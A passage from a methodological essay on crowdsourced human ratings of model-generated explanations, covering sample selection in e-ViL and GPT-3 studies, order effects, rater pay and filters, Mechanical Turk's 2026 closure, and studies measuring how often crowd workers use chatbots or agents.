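Both protocols leave out explanations of wrong answers, so each model has its own sample of questions, all of which it answered correctly. A weak model's sample is therefore easier than a stronger model's, which includes harder questions that the weak model got wrong.

The samples can differ a lot. On VCR's questions about film scenes, the model PJ-X answered 39.0% correctly and *e-ViL*'s own model, e-UG, answered 69.8%. At those rates, PJ-X needs about 770 questions to reach 300 right answers, and e-UG needs about 430. PJ-X would get only about 168 of those first 430 right, so at least 130 of its 300 explanations concern questions that are not in e-UG's sample. This difference probably makes PJ-X look better. But VCR is multiple choice with four options, so some of PJ-X's right answers must be lucky guesses, which may be harder for it to explain.

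Multiplying by accuracy, as *e-ViL*'s overall score does, keeps weak models from benefiting. On VQA-X, the questions about photographs, e-UG gets 0.805 × 0.715 = 0.576. This changes the order of the other three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Explanation score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 |
| RVT | 68.6 | 67.1 | 46.0 |
| PJ-X | 76.4 | 65.4 | 49.9 |
| FME | 75.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 |

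RVT has the second-best explanations but comes last overall. The original RVT only explained answers that people supplied, so *e-ViL* added a component to answer the questions. RVT's last place therefore reflects the accuracy of a component that wasn't part of the original model. The explanation score is the better measure of which model explains best, with the caveat about unequal samples. The overall score measures how often a model gives both a right answer and a good reason.

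Multiplying accuracy by the explanation score also lets accuracy dominate the result when it varies more across models than the explanation score does. On VCR, the best model's accuracy is 1.8 times the worst model's, but its explanation score is only 1.2 times as high.

Wiegreffe and colleagues avoided the selection problem by giving GPT-3 the correct answers, so every set of explanations covers the same 250 randomly chosen questions and the same answers. When they rated explanations themselves in pilots, they found it hard not to mark down those for answers they disagreed with, so they told raters to accept the given answer. They warn that rating explanations only for correctly answered questions may overestimate quality.

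GPT-3 answered 127 of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly. On a scale from −1 to 1, its explanations for those questions averaged 0.7 for supporting the answer, compared with 0.3 for the questions it got wrong. They also scored higher on factuality (0.9 to 0.7) but lower on new information (0.0 to 0.3). Acceptability was 0.5 for both groups, so choosing only correct answers would have raised the score for support from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing acceptability. On the SNLI sentence pairs, by contrast, explanations were slightly more acceptable for the pairs GPT-3 got wrong (0.1) than for those it got right (−0.1).

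The warning therefore holds for some qualities and some tasks. But raters saw GPT-3's explanations for the dataset's answer, even where GPT-3 had answered differently, so the check does not show how they would have rated GPT-3's explanations for its own wrong answers.

Giving the model an answer to explain is also the main source of bias in the design. The ratings measure how well the model can justify that answer, even when it would have produced a different one. People who use a model see explanations of its own answers, some of which are wrong, and none of these protocols includes ratings of explanations for those wrong answers.

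### Order, practice and fatigue

The best direct evidence on order comes from other kinds of crowd work. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed several existing datasets to test whether a worker's judgement of one item affects the next. They fitted this model:

score = β0 + β1 × (worker's previous score) + β2 × (reference score) + noise

The reference score stands for the item's real quality, as judged by experts or by the average of many workers. If people judge each item on its merits, β1 is zero. A positive β1 means that scores are pulled towards the previous score, as anchoring would predict. A negative β1 means that scores tend to move away from the previous score, perhaps because people contrast the item with the last one or feel that a "false" is due after several "true" answers.

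In two of the datasets, workers chose between two answers. Ten workers per HIT judged whether one sentence follows from another, 20 pairs at a time, or which of two events came first, 10 pairs at a time. Among workers who usually agreed with the experts, β1 was −0.17 for the sentences and −0.57 for the events, so in the event task, giving one answer cut the odds of giving it again on the next item by about 43%. A third dataset, of emotion ratings for 100 news headlines, showed no significant effect among the better workers.

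The closest match to plausibility ratings is a dataset of machine translations that workers scored on a 100-point scale. It had 12 HITs of 100 translations each, with at least 15 workers per HIT. β1 was positive but small (0.03) for the best workers, and 0.19 for workers whose submissions had been rejected as careless.

A rater's score for an item can depend on the item before it. Mathur and colleagues found that, with one worker per translation, translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order and so shared the same bias. Giving each worker a separate random order turns the bias into noise that averages out.

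Placing a model's outputs at random positions largely protects its average score from order effects. It gives less protection to the scores of individual explanations, which Wiegreffe and colleagues used to train their filter and *e-ViL* used to test automatic metrics.

During a long task, people may improve with practice or get tired. In the translation data, the order effect (β1) for the best workers fell from 0.044 in the first third of the HIT to 0.015 in the last, which suggests that they were still settling into the scale at the start. By this measure, a hundred items did not tire them. The median *e-ViL* rater gave only 34 ratings, about as many as the first third of a translation HIT, where the order effect was strongest. Short HITs limit boredom, but many of their ratings come from people still learning the scale.

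*Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) describes a way to separate the effects of practice from those of fatigue. The researchers placed items of one type at three positions in a sequence and rotated them through all six possible orders, so that harder items did not appear more often at any one position. They predicted that errors from inexperience would become less common over the sequence and careless slips more common towards the end. The same method would work for plausibility ratings, with a few known explanations rotated through a HIT.

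Putting more items in a batch is unlikely to make plausibility ratings more consistent. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (2017), a study of a large crowdsourcing marketplace, found that workers disagreed less in batches with more items, possibly because large batches attract more serious workers or because people improve as they go. But the effect was clear for harder jobs, such as looking up information on the web, and insignificant for simple rating tasks.

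### Separate batches or mixed ones

Rating each model in its own batch keeps raters from contrasting models directly, but it makes each model's score depend partly on the day and the group of raters. If one model scores five points more than another, its explanations may be better, or its raters may have been more generous.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured how much scores for the same texts can vary. They had Mechanical Turk workers rate 200 short human-written stories on four qualities, from 1 to 5, with three workers per story. They ran the task on three weekdays with different workers each time, keeping the start time and entry requirements the same.

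| Quality | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.00 | 3.86 | 3.98 |
| Coherence | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.05 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| Likability | 3.37 | 3.73 | 3.42 |

The drop of 0.25 in relevance is about 6% of the scale. In *e-ViL*, e-UG's average explanation score was 5.7 points out of 100 above that of the next-best model, and on VCR the lead was only 3.3. The drop in relevance was measured on stories rather than explanations, and *e-ViL* raters had a reference text beside them. Still, a difference of this size between two separate batches could come from the raters alone.

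A few prolific workers can skew a comparison between models, for example if a strict one rates one model's batch and skips another's. Karpinska and colleagues found that most workers rated only one or two stories, while a handful rated more than half of them. In *e-ViL*, the number of ratings per person ranged from 16 to 1,244. *Style Over Substance* (2023), a study of how people judge chatbot answers, limited each worker's influence by setting a cap of 20 judgements, which spread the work over 377 people.

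Raters' standards can drift between batches even when the same people rate every batch. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in NLP papers, including whether each one was annoying. One annotator marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a later batch, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness during a session doesn't explain the rise. Because the items appeared in random order, the change affected all groups of papers alike and did little harm to comparisons between them.

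Plausibility studies get the same protection from a mixed design, in which researchers shuffle all of the models' explanations into one release so that a strict rater or an unusual day affects every model about equally. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), a study of text generation methods, went further and showed each rater several systems' outputs for the same prompt, along with the human reference, in random order.

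The drawback of mixing models is the contrast effect that separate batches are meant to prevent. Its size depends on how the researchers mix the models. The translation results suggest that the effect is small when explanations of different questions follow one another. With a β1 of 0.03, rating two models separately rather than mixed would change the gap between them by only about 3% of its size. Putting texts for the same prompt side by side has a much larger effect. Karpinska and colleagues found that human stories and stories by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, got similar average scores when each worker saw only one kind. Workers who saw both for the same prompt rated the human stories significantly higher.

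That contrast helped the raters notice a real difference, but it also makes a model's score depend on which other explanations the raters see. A 0.65 in one study may not be equivalent to a 0.65 in another with stronger models, and a researcher who adds a new model later has to have the old ones rated again. *e-ViL* was meant to be a reusable benchmark, which is a good reason to rate models separately. For a single study of a fixed set of models, mixing them is safer. Showing each rater a given question only once, with the model chosen at random, avoids most of the contrast and still spreads drift evenly across the models.

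### Using reference explanations to detect drift

Researchers who use separate batches can check for drift with the reference explanations, because those texts stay the same between batches. Suppose model A scores 70 in a batch where the references score 80, and model B scores 66 in a batch where the same references score 74. A's raw score is four points higher, but B's raters scored the references six points lower, which suggests that they were stricter. A is ten points below the references, while B is only eight below.

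*e-ViL* did a version of this for each rater, using an alternative score that gives a generated explanation 1 if the rater judged it at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise. A strict rater marks down both texts, so strictness largely cancels out. e-UG still scored clearly highest, and RVT still beat PJ-X. This is better evidence for e-UG's lead than the raw averages, although the score doesn't measure absolute quality.

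When each model has its own sample of questions, the references differ too, so the correction should compare only the references that the batches share. Chance also produces small differences. In FEB, the standard error of the reference scores is about 1.5 points, so two batches with different questions could differ by around four points without any real drift.

Showing the reference next to the model's explanation creates a harder problem. The reference may look better beside a bad explanation and worse beside a brilliant one, even though raters don't know which is which. A change in the reference score can therefore come from the raters or from the model. To separate the two, researchers can hide the same few pairs of explanations in every batch. If the scores for those pairs change, the cause is the raters or the day of the rating.

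Both protocols collected reference ratings in every batch, but their main results give a single reference score per dataset. Marasović and colleagues state that theirs is the average of four batches, one for each model. That average doesn't show whether GPT-3's raters were more generous than the others. Publishing the four numbers separately would have taken one more row per model. A more expensive check is to repeat the whole evaluation and see whether the models rank in the same order. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) sets this standard for ratings of machine translation.

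## Recruiting, testing and paying raters

Repeating an evaluation requires hiring raters again, and the scores depend partly on who the raters are and how long they spend on each explanation. Researchers select raters with filters and entry tests. They influence how long raters spend mainly through pay, because raters paid a fixed sum per task earn more per hour by working faster.

### What a few cents buys

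A rater's hourly wage is the payment per task divided by the number of hours the task takes. Marasović and colleagues paid $1 for a HIT of ten items with two explanations each. To earn $15 an hour, a rater had to finish the HIT in four minutes, or 24 seconds per item. Except on ECQA, raters also had to answer the question in that time. A rater who took 50 seconds per item would have earned $7.20 an hour, just under the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

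Jiang and colleagues paid 5 cents per explanation, which they estimated at about $10 an hour. That implies about 18 seconds per explanation. The table shows how much time these payments allow per explanation at three hourly wages. The last three rows do the same for the payments made by Wiegreffe and colleagues.

| Task | Payment per explanation | Time at $7.25 an hour | Time at $10 an hour | Time at $15 an hour |
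|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten items with two explanations each, $1 | 5 cents | 25 s | 18 s | 12 s |
| One explanation, two-stage rating, 5 cents | 5 cents | 25 s | 18 s | 12 s |
| Accept or reject five explanations, 20 cents | 4 cents | 20 s | 14 s | 10 s |
| Choose between two explanations, 12 cents | 6 cents | 30 s | 22 s | 14 s |
| Rate one explanation on several qualities, 25 cents | 25 cents | 124 s | 90 s | 60 s |

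Four of the five tasks paid between 4 and 6 cents per explanation. The task in the last row paid more because it had up to five questions about each explanation.

The accept-or-reject task took 35 to 39 seconds for five explanations, or seven to eight seconds each. The job question and its answer have ten words, and GPT-3's explanation has 14. At four words a second, an ordinary speed for silent reading, a rater would need 20 seconds to read the question, its answer and five explanations of that length, leaving three or four seconds for each decision. In that time a rater can notice bad grammar or a restated answer, but can't look anything up.

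The two-stage task could leave raters even less time to think. In the item about whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, the question, the answer and one of the model-written explanations total 56 words, which take 14 of the 18 seconds to read. According to the explanation, the wall is 1,948 km long and the teams play in Los Angeles and Chicago. Those cities are about 2,800 km apart, so a wall of that length would not connect them, and the explanation undermines the answer "true" that it is supposed to justify. Few people would work that out in the remaining four seconds. A rater who took a full minute to check would have earned $3 an hour.

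Some items were less rushed than this. Jiang and colleagues warned raters that the same question might come up again with a different explanation, and a repeated question takes less time to read. Quick judgements may also be the right measure for predicting how an explanation strikes a casual reader, but they are weaker evidence that a careful reader would find it plausible.

### Pay, quality and unpaid time

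None of these studies can show whether higher pay would have produced better judgements, because raters in each study were paid a single rate for a given task. To test this properly, researchers would pay two similar groups of raters different rates to judge the same explanations, including some with known faults, like the wall that is too short, and see whether the better-paid group caught more of the faults.

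A higher payment per task may not be enough on its own. At 10 cents per explanation instead of 5, a rater could spend 36 seconds on each one and still earn $10 an hour. But a rater who kept to 18 seconds would earn $20 an hour, so the higher payment gives raters time to work carefully but no reason to do so. A bonus for catching the planted faults would reward care more directly.

A median working time also doesn't show how much raters differ. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' comparisons, a rater at the median pace earned about $14 an hour, but someone who needed 45 seconds per pair earned $9.60. Raters sped up as they did more HITs, so those who did only a few probably earned the least per hour. When 19 people rated ECQA's explanations on several qualities, half of them did seven HITs or fewer and earned at most $1.75 each in total.

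Those figures count only time spent on the task itself. For a hypothetical worker who spends ten minutes looking for tasks for every 50 minutes of rating, an hourly wage of $15 falls to $12.50. If requesters then refuse to pay for a tenth of the work, it falls to $11.25. Quality checks in plausibility studies can also add unpaid time. Raters for Marasović and colleagues could not submit a HIT while any of their answers to the questions were wrong, so they had to find and correct the mistakes or give up the dollar.

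### Workers' accounts

Krista Pawloski, who started on Mechanical Turk in 2008 and later worked there full time, described the conditions in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an October 2026 article in the magazine In These Times. Requesters often paid far below the minimum wage, and they could deny that a worker had done a job and refuse payment without consequences. Some tasks took much longer than advertised. Pawloski cites a 2016 Pew Research Center study that found more than half of the workers made less than $7.25 an hour. This suggests that $10 or $15 an hour was good pay by the platform's standards, but the figure is ten years old and covers all kinds of tasks, so it doesn't show what plausibility raters earned.

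Kauffman (2026) gives a similar account in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Kauffman, who turned to the platform for full-time work after an illness, writes that a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines but the work was typically underpaid. Workers also faced mass rejections, in which a requester refuses many completed tasks at once, and suspensions caused by faulty algorithms. Computer Weekly reported that hundreds of workers lost access to their accounts from 16 May 2024, apparently because of a glitch in Amazon's payments system. A study running that month could have lost raters for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

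Workers warned each other about bad requesters through Turkopticon, a worker-run organisation with a database of more than half a million reviews. Low pay or unfair rejections could therefore drive away some of the experienced workers a research group most wanted to recruit.

Rejecting plausibility ratings is especially awkward because there is often no right answer to check them against. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked workers whether explanations from CoS-E and ECQA supplied useful background knowledge. (The lead author is not the Sun who wrote the 2026 thesis.) The researchers warned on the task page that they might reject poor work and block the worker from all their future tasks. This warning may discourage random clicking, but it also gives an honest rater with unusual views a reason to guess what the researchers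 think.

### Filters on who can take part

Most of these studies admitted only workers with a good record. *e-ViL* required a past acceptance rate of 98%, and Sun and colleagues required more than 99% and over 1,000 completed HITs. Wiegreffe and colleagues required 98% and 5,000 approved HITs, and also excluded anyone they had blocked in earlier studies.

A worker's approval rate depends on how past requesters behaved as well as on how the worker performed. Someone with 5,000 approved HITs can have only about 100 rejections before falling below 98%. If a single requester rejects 200 of that person's HITs, the person needs a total of 9,800 approvals to get back to 98%. Sun and colleagues' rule excluded a worker with 1,000 completed HITs once ten had been rejected.

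The approval rate can also overstate the quality of a worker's work. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the platform automatically approved any HIT that the requester had neither approved nor rejected within 30 days. A worker could therefore get a high rate partly from tasks that nobody checked.

Researchers use location as a stand-in for fluent English. Sun and colleagues recruited only in the United States, while Wiegreffe and colleagues also allowed Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Wiegreffe's team admit that this method is rough, and say that widening the list often makes little difference, because colleagues of theirs who tried it still found more than 90% of their workers in the United States or Canada. They attribute this to how the platform paid people. They also caution that other populations might judge the same explanations quite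 differently. A plausibility score from these studies therefore mostly measures what North American crowd workers find convincing.

Sun and colleagues recruited from a list of people who had worked on their earlier projects. In one check, workers' labels matched the researchers' on 92 of 100 CoS-E explanations, both for whether the explanation added background knowledge and for whether it gave away the answer. This is good evidence that the instructions were clear to those workers, but weaker evidence that new workers would have given the same labels, since people who have worked for a group before may have learned what it wants.

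### Entry tests: competence or agreement

Wiegreffe and colleagues paid $2.25 for an entry test of three HITs in the same format as their ratings on several qualities. At $15 an hour, that allows three minutes per explanation, compared with about one minute in the main study. Seventeen people took the first version, and the researchers scored them by comparing their responses with the researchers' own. Scores ranged from 5 to 14 out of 18, with a median of 11. The researchers read the answers to decide whom to admit, found that a cut-off at the median would have selected nearly the same people, and used 11 as the pass mark from then on.

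These scores are low. Most of the questions were yes-or-no, so random answers would earn roughly six to eight points, and even the best candidate differed from the researchers on four questions. The candidates may have been careless, or reasonable people may disagree about what makes a good explanation.

The test cannot separate these possibilities because it mixes two kinds of question. Questions about grammar usually have a right answer, but questions about whether new information is relevant to justifying an answer often don't. Wiegreffe and colleagues say they purposely left the meaning of "relevant" to the rater, yet candidates lost points if they interpreted it differently from the researchers. Two careful readers could disagree about GPT-3's "a positive outcome", for example, but only one would match the answer key. The test therefore selects partly for competence and partly for agreement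 with the researchers, who also wrote the examples that GPT-3 imitated. Raters chosen this way may judge GPT-3's explanations more favorably than unselected raters would.

Questions with known answers avoid much of this problem. For SNLI, Wiegreffe and colleagues added an eight-question test on labelling sentence pairs, which paid $1.25 and required at least seven points to pass. Someone who fails it probably can't tell whether an explanation of a sentence pair makes sense, whatever kind of explanation they prefer. Jiang and colleagues also reused a qualification test from an earlier study on sentence pairs. That test is less likely to select raters who share the researchers' views on explanations, but passing it doesn't show that a rater can recognise an empty explanation.

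Researchers could measure how much an entry test matters by letting a small group of candidates who failed it rate some of the same explanations. If their ratings rank the models in the same order, the choice of pass mark matters little; if not, the published ranking holds only for people who share the researchers' standards.

### How few people may stand behind a score

A study can collect thousands of ratings from very few people. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained and tuned their filter for SNLI explanations on accept-or-reject judgements from 14 raters, so it learned to predict the preferences of a small group. The raters did 3,000 HITs with five explanations each, for a total of 15,000 judgements. The median rater did 128.5 HITs, but the mean was 214.3, so the seven busiest must have done at least 70% of the work.

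Other parts of the study relied on even fewer people. Seven raters compared GPT-3's explanations written from CoS-E examples with those written from the researchers' own examples. Each of the 250 pairs needed three votes, so the average rater voted on 107 of them. Six people rated the filtered SNLI explanations on several qualities.

*e-ViL* collected its ratings from more than 200 people. The busiest rater supplied 6.5% of the ratings, less than the average rater's share of those SNLI judgements (7.1%). However, a single person could supply up to a third of the roughly 1,600 ratings for each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the busiest rater could have had a large influence on two or three combinations.

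If one person does a fifth of the work and accepts explanations 30 percentage points more often than everyone else, the overall acceptance rate is six points higher than the other raters' rate. Having the same people rate another thousand explanations doesn't remove this error, and the usual margins of error don't reveal it. Marasović and colleagues, for example, calculated theirs from the average scores of 360 explanations, which mainly shows how much the result might change with other explanations, not with other raters.

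Wiegreffe and colleagues tested for this by having 1,250 SNLI explanations judged again by people who had taken no part in their earlier tasks.

| Explanations accepted by | Original raters (11 people) | New raters (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters | 181 | 171 |
| Two of three | 166 | 179 |
| One of three | 225 | 234 |
| None | 678 | 666 |

The totals barely changed, but two groups can reach similar totals while accepting different explanations. The filter's picks give a partial check on this. Of the explanations it picked, one per sentence pair, the original raters unanimously approved 38.7% and the new raters 35.0%. This suggests that the filter had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But both groups had to meet the study's entry requirements, so the result is little evidence of how people outside that pool would judge the same explanations.

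With fewer raters, each gets more practice with the scale, and researchers can afford to train them properly. Readers can weigh these advantages against the risk of narrow tastes only if the paper reports how many raters there were and how much work each one did. Wiegreffe and colleagues report the number of raters and their median and mean workload for every run, which made the calculations above possible.

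### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk permanently on 30 September 2026. The platform had stopped accepting new customers in July, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon gave no reason for the closure beyond an "assessment". Workers had about a month's notice, and Kauffman writes that most of those she encountered heard the news from one another. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon services that offered human labelling and review.

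Amazon named no official replacement for Mechanical Turk, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Much of the work had already moved to companies such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, the platform that Palta and colleagues used. The Next Web says the newer firms sell curated workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks for a few cents each.

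Researchers can still reuse the old questions, such as the questionnaires *e-ViL* published for that purpose, but they can't recreate the old pool of raters. Approval rates and task counts were tied to Mechanical Turk accounts, so a rule such as "above 98%, with more than 5,000 approved HITs" has no exact equivalent on another platform. Researchers also can't use Mechanical Turk to invite back the people who passed their entry tests.

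Scores from separate batches are hard to compare even on one platform, and changing platforms adds differences in pay and in raters' familiarity with the task. If the new raters are specialists, their scores also measure something different, because an explanation that satisfies a casual reader may not convince an expert.

The safest solution is to mix the old explanations in with the new ones and have the new raters judge both. This works only if the original researchers kept or published the explanations, not just the scores. The cost is modest. With three raters for each of 360 items, as in Marasović and colleagues' design, rating one model on one dataset costs $108 in wages at $15 an hour and 24 seconds per item. Allowing a more comfortable 45 seconds raises that to about $203, before platform fees.

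Researchers who never reported what they paid raters in the original studies have until 28 January 2027 to download their Mechanical Turk transaction history, after which it will no longer be available.

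## Raters who use AI to answer

Raters can ask a chatbot whether an explanation is convincing and submit its answer as their own. The dataset then records a model's rating as a person's. Some researchers deliberately use models as raters, but they know the ratings come from a model.

The damage to a score depends on the share of ratings that come from AI, *s*, and on how far the AI's judgements differ from people's:

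published score = (1 − *s*) × people's average + *s* × AI's average

Suppose people would rate a set of explanations 0.60 on average and a chatbot would rate it 0.80. If the chatbot supplies 8% of the ratings, the published score is 0.616. That error of 0.016 is smaller than the day-to-day differences that Karpinska and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk. If the chatbot supplies 84%, the score is 0.768 and mostly reflects the chatbot's ratings.

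### Occasional help and full delegation

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reply to Westwood* that warnings about AI in online surveys lump together very different behaviour. A person may ask a chatbot for help with a few answers, or give the whole study to a browser agent, a program that reads and operates web pages by itself. It would be harder still to run agents that hold their own accounts on a recruitment platform and take studies unaided, because they would have to keep up a believable identity and history.

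Seeing a model's suggestions can move people's answers closer to the model's, even when they make the final choice. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers, who labelled quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Among workers who saw no suggestions, the labels chosen by most of the five workers on a quote had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. Among workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%. The suggestions didn't save the workers time, but they did make them more confident.

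The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels, treating the workers' labels as correct. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's labels were the same both times. A plausibility study could be skewed in the same way if raters consulted the model whose explanations they were rating. The comparison is imperfect because these workers saw suggestions they hadn't asked for, and someone who seeks out a chatbot's opinion may follow it more or less closely.

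Full delegation is technically possible. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Delegation has also become cheap. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete a survey that paid human participants £0.75. The commercial models cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey, and three free models ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity. Cost therefore no longer rules out delegation, though the researchers say they haven't shown that it would be profitable on a large scale.

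### How many crowd workers use AI

Most measurements come from tasks that involve writing. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 161 people on Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts, and estimated with a text classifier that about a third of the summaries came from a model. The paper first appeared in October 2023, so the estimate is older than its publication date suggests. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so it probably attracts more AI use than most tasks.

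Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a more ordinary task, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy with both multiple-choice and written questions. They recruited 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025, all with approval rates above 98%, and recorded their keystrokes, copying and pasting, tab switches and mouse clicks. After going through the responses by hand, they settled on three signs of AI use:

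- The participant copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere.
- The participant pasted text at least once for every written question.
- The participant admitted using AI when asked at the end.

These signs flagged 4 of the 50 people (8%) who took the basic survey on Prolific and 41 of the 49 (83.7%) who took it on Mechanical Turk. With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be from 3% to 19% on Prolific and from 71% to 91% on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk range may be too narrow, because 40.8% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses and may not have been acting independently.

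The flags are also only inferences, because Xu and Malkin had no way of knowing who had used AI. Someone who drafted answers in a separate document and pasted them in would be wrongly flagged, and AI use that left none of these traces would be missed. Two researchers also judged the written answers by eye, but they took 11 flagged participants for genuine and suspected six who hadn't been flagged.

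The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but it makes the paper's other comparisons harder to interpret. Of the 46 people flagged in the main conditions, 41 were on Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 people not flagged were on Prolific. Xu and Malkin report that suspected AI users wrote longer answers and failed more comprehension questions, but this may partly reflect differences between the two platforms' workers.

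*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific with their submitted answers, to check whether each person could have typed those answers. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for automated agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried their tests on agents and on people they had verified in person, then used the tests on seven platforms.

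| Study | Platform | Behaviour measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 2023 | Summaries classed as AI-written | 33% to 35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May to July 2025 | Answers the person could not have typed | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | Copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% |
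| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | Copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 83.7% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Automated agents | 11% to 16% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Nine other platforms | Automated agents | 1% or less |
| Chen, Urminsky and colleagues | Seven platforms | Failing tests for AI agents | 6% to 41% |

The two figures for Mechanical Turk are compatible because a person who pastes in a chatbot's answers is not an automated agent. Gordon and colleagues suspect that most of the agents they detected were scripted bots, since their responses were much worse than a chatbot's.

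The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Of the people Chen, Urminsky and colleagues had checked in person, 2.4% also failed the tests, so the lowest rate, 6%, might mean that a little under 4% were real agents. The highest, 41%, is far too high for false alarms to explain. Gordon and colleagues' figures may be too low. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study, built the detection tool and employs two of its authors, and the participants all had high approval ratings. In a pilot, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't given them the tool.

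Researchers' own impressions are less precise. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed some that came from AI. This doesn't measure how many crowd workers use AI, and researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond. But some researchers may have missed AI answers, since the figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

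### A click leaves nothing to read

None of these rates is for plausibility ratings. AI use is harder to detect in those ratings than in written answers, where style, length or odd wording can reveal it, because a click on "weak yes" looks the same whether a person or a model chose it.

In late 2025, Rilla and colleagues asked 3,242 people on Prolific for five words or phrases they associated with artificial intelligence, four ratings from 0 to 10, and a written reason for one of the ratings. In early 2026, they had nine AI agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Every agent failed at least one of the checks built into the survey, but no single check reliably caught them all. The researchers then measured how far each agent's responses were from the average person's. The written answers clearly separated all nine agents from people, but the ratings and the records of timing and mouse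 activity did not.

Those four ratings are the closest thing in this research to a plausibility score, and a plausibility scale often has fewer options. When a question has only four possible answers and real people choose all of them, no single answer suggests that a rater used AI.

Researchers also can't assume that someone who used AI for the written questions used it for the ratings. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users differed from other participants on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions. But only 67.4% of them passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly. Some of them had probably pasted in AI-written text and then clicked through the rest without reading. In the keystroke study, the people flagged also gave less consistent answers on questionnaire scales, which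 fits this explanation.

Carelessness may well be a more common problem than AI use in rating tasks. Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters took seven or eight seconds to accept or reject an explanation, and consulting a chatbot would take longer. A rater who wants to save effort can click an answer without reading carefully. Chatbots become more tempting when explanations are long or technical, and a browser agent can do the whole task with no effort from the rater.

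Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a statistical test that needs only the answers raters select. Agreement between raters isn't enough, since raters who copy the same chatbot will also agree closely. The researchers therefore have a model label the same items, and test whether a rater agrees with other raters in ways that the model's labels don't predict.

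Suppose that, among the explanations the model calls convincing, honest raters accept 70%, and two honest raters agree on the same explanation 75% of the time. Their verdicts on two different explanations would match by chance 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. An honest rater's score is the difference, 0.75 − 0.58 = 0.17. A rater who copies the model accepts every explanation in this group, and so matches an honest rater 70% of the time whether they judge the same explanation or different ones. The copier's score is therefore zero.

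Zhang and colleagues tried this on two real datasets, replacing some of the workers with simulated cheaters who copied a model, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. In one dataset, people said which of two chatbot answers they preferred, a task similar to comparing explanations head to head. On that dataset, a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of the older methods. On three tasks about offensive comments, the real worker scored higher between 85% and 94% of the time.

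Some real workers still scored below the average cheater. They may have been careless, rated difficult items, or held unusual opinions. The method also needs many ratings from each person. Workers in the preference dataset averaged about 180 ratings, while the median rater in *e-ViL* gave 34. The method is therefore better suited to estimating how far a whole dataset can be trusted than to accusing individuals.

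### Safeguards and their cost to honest raters

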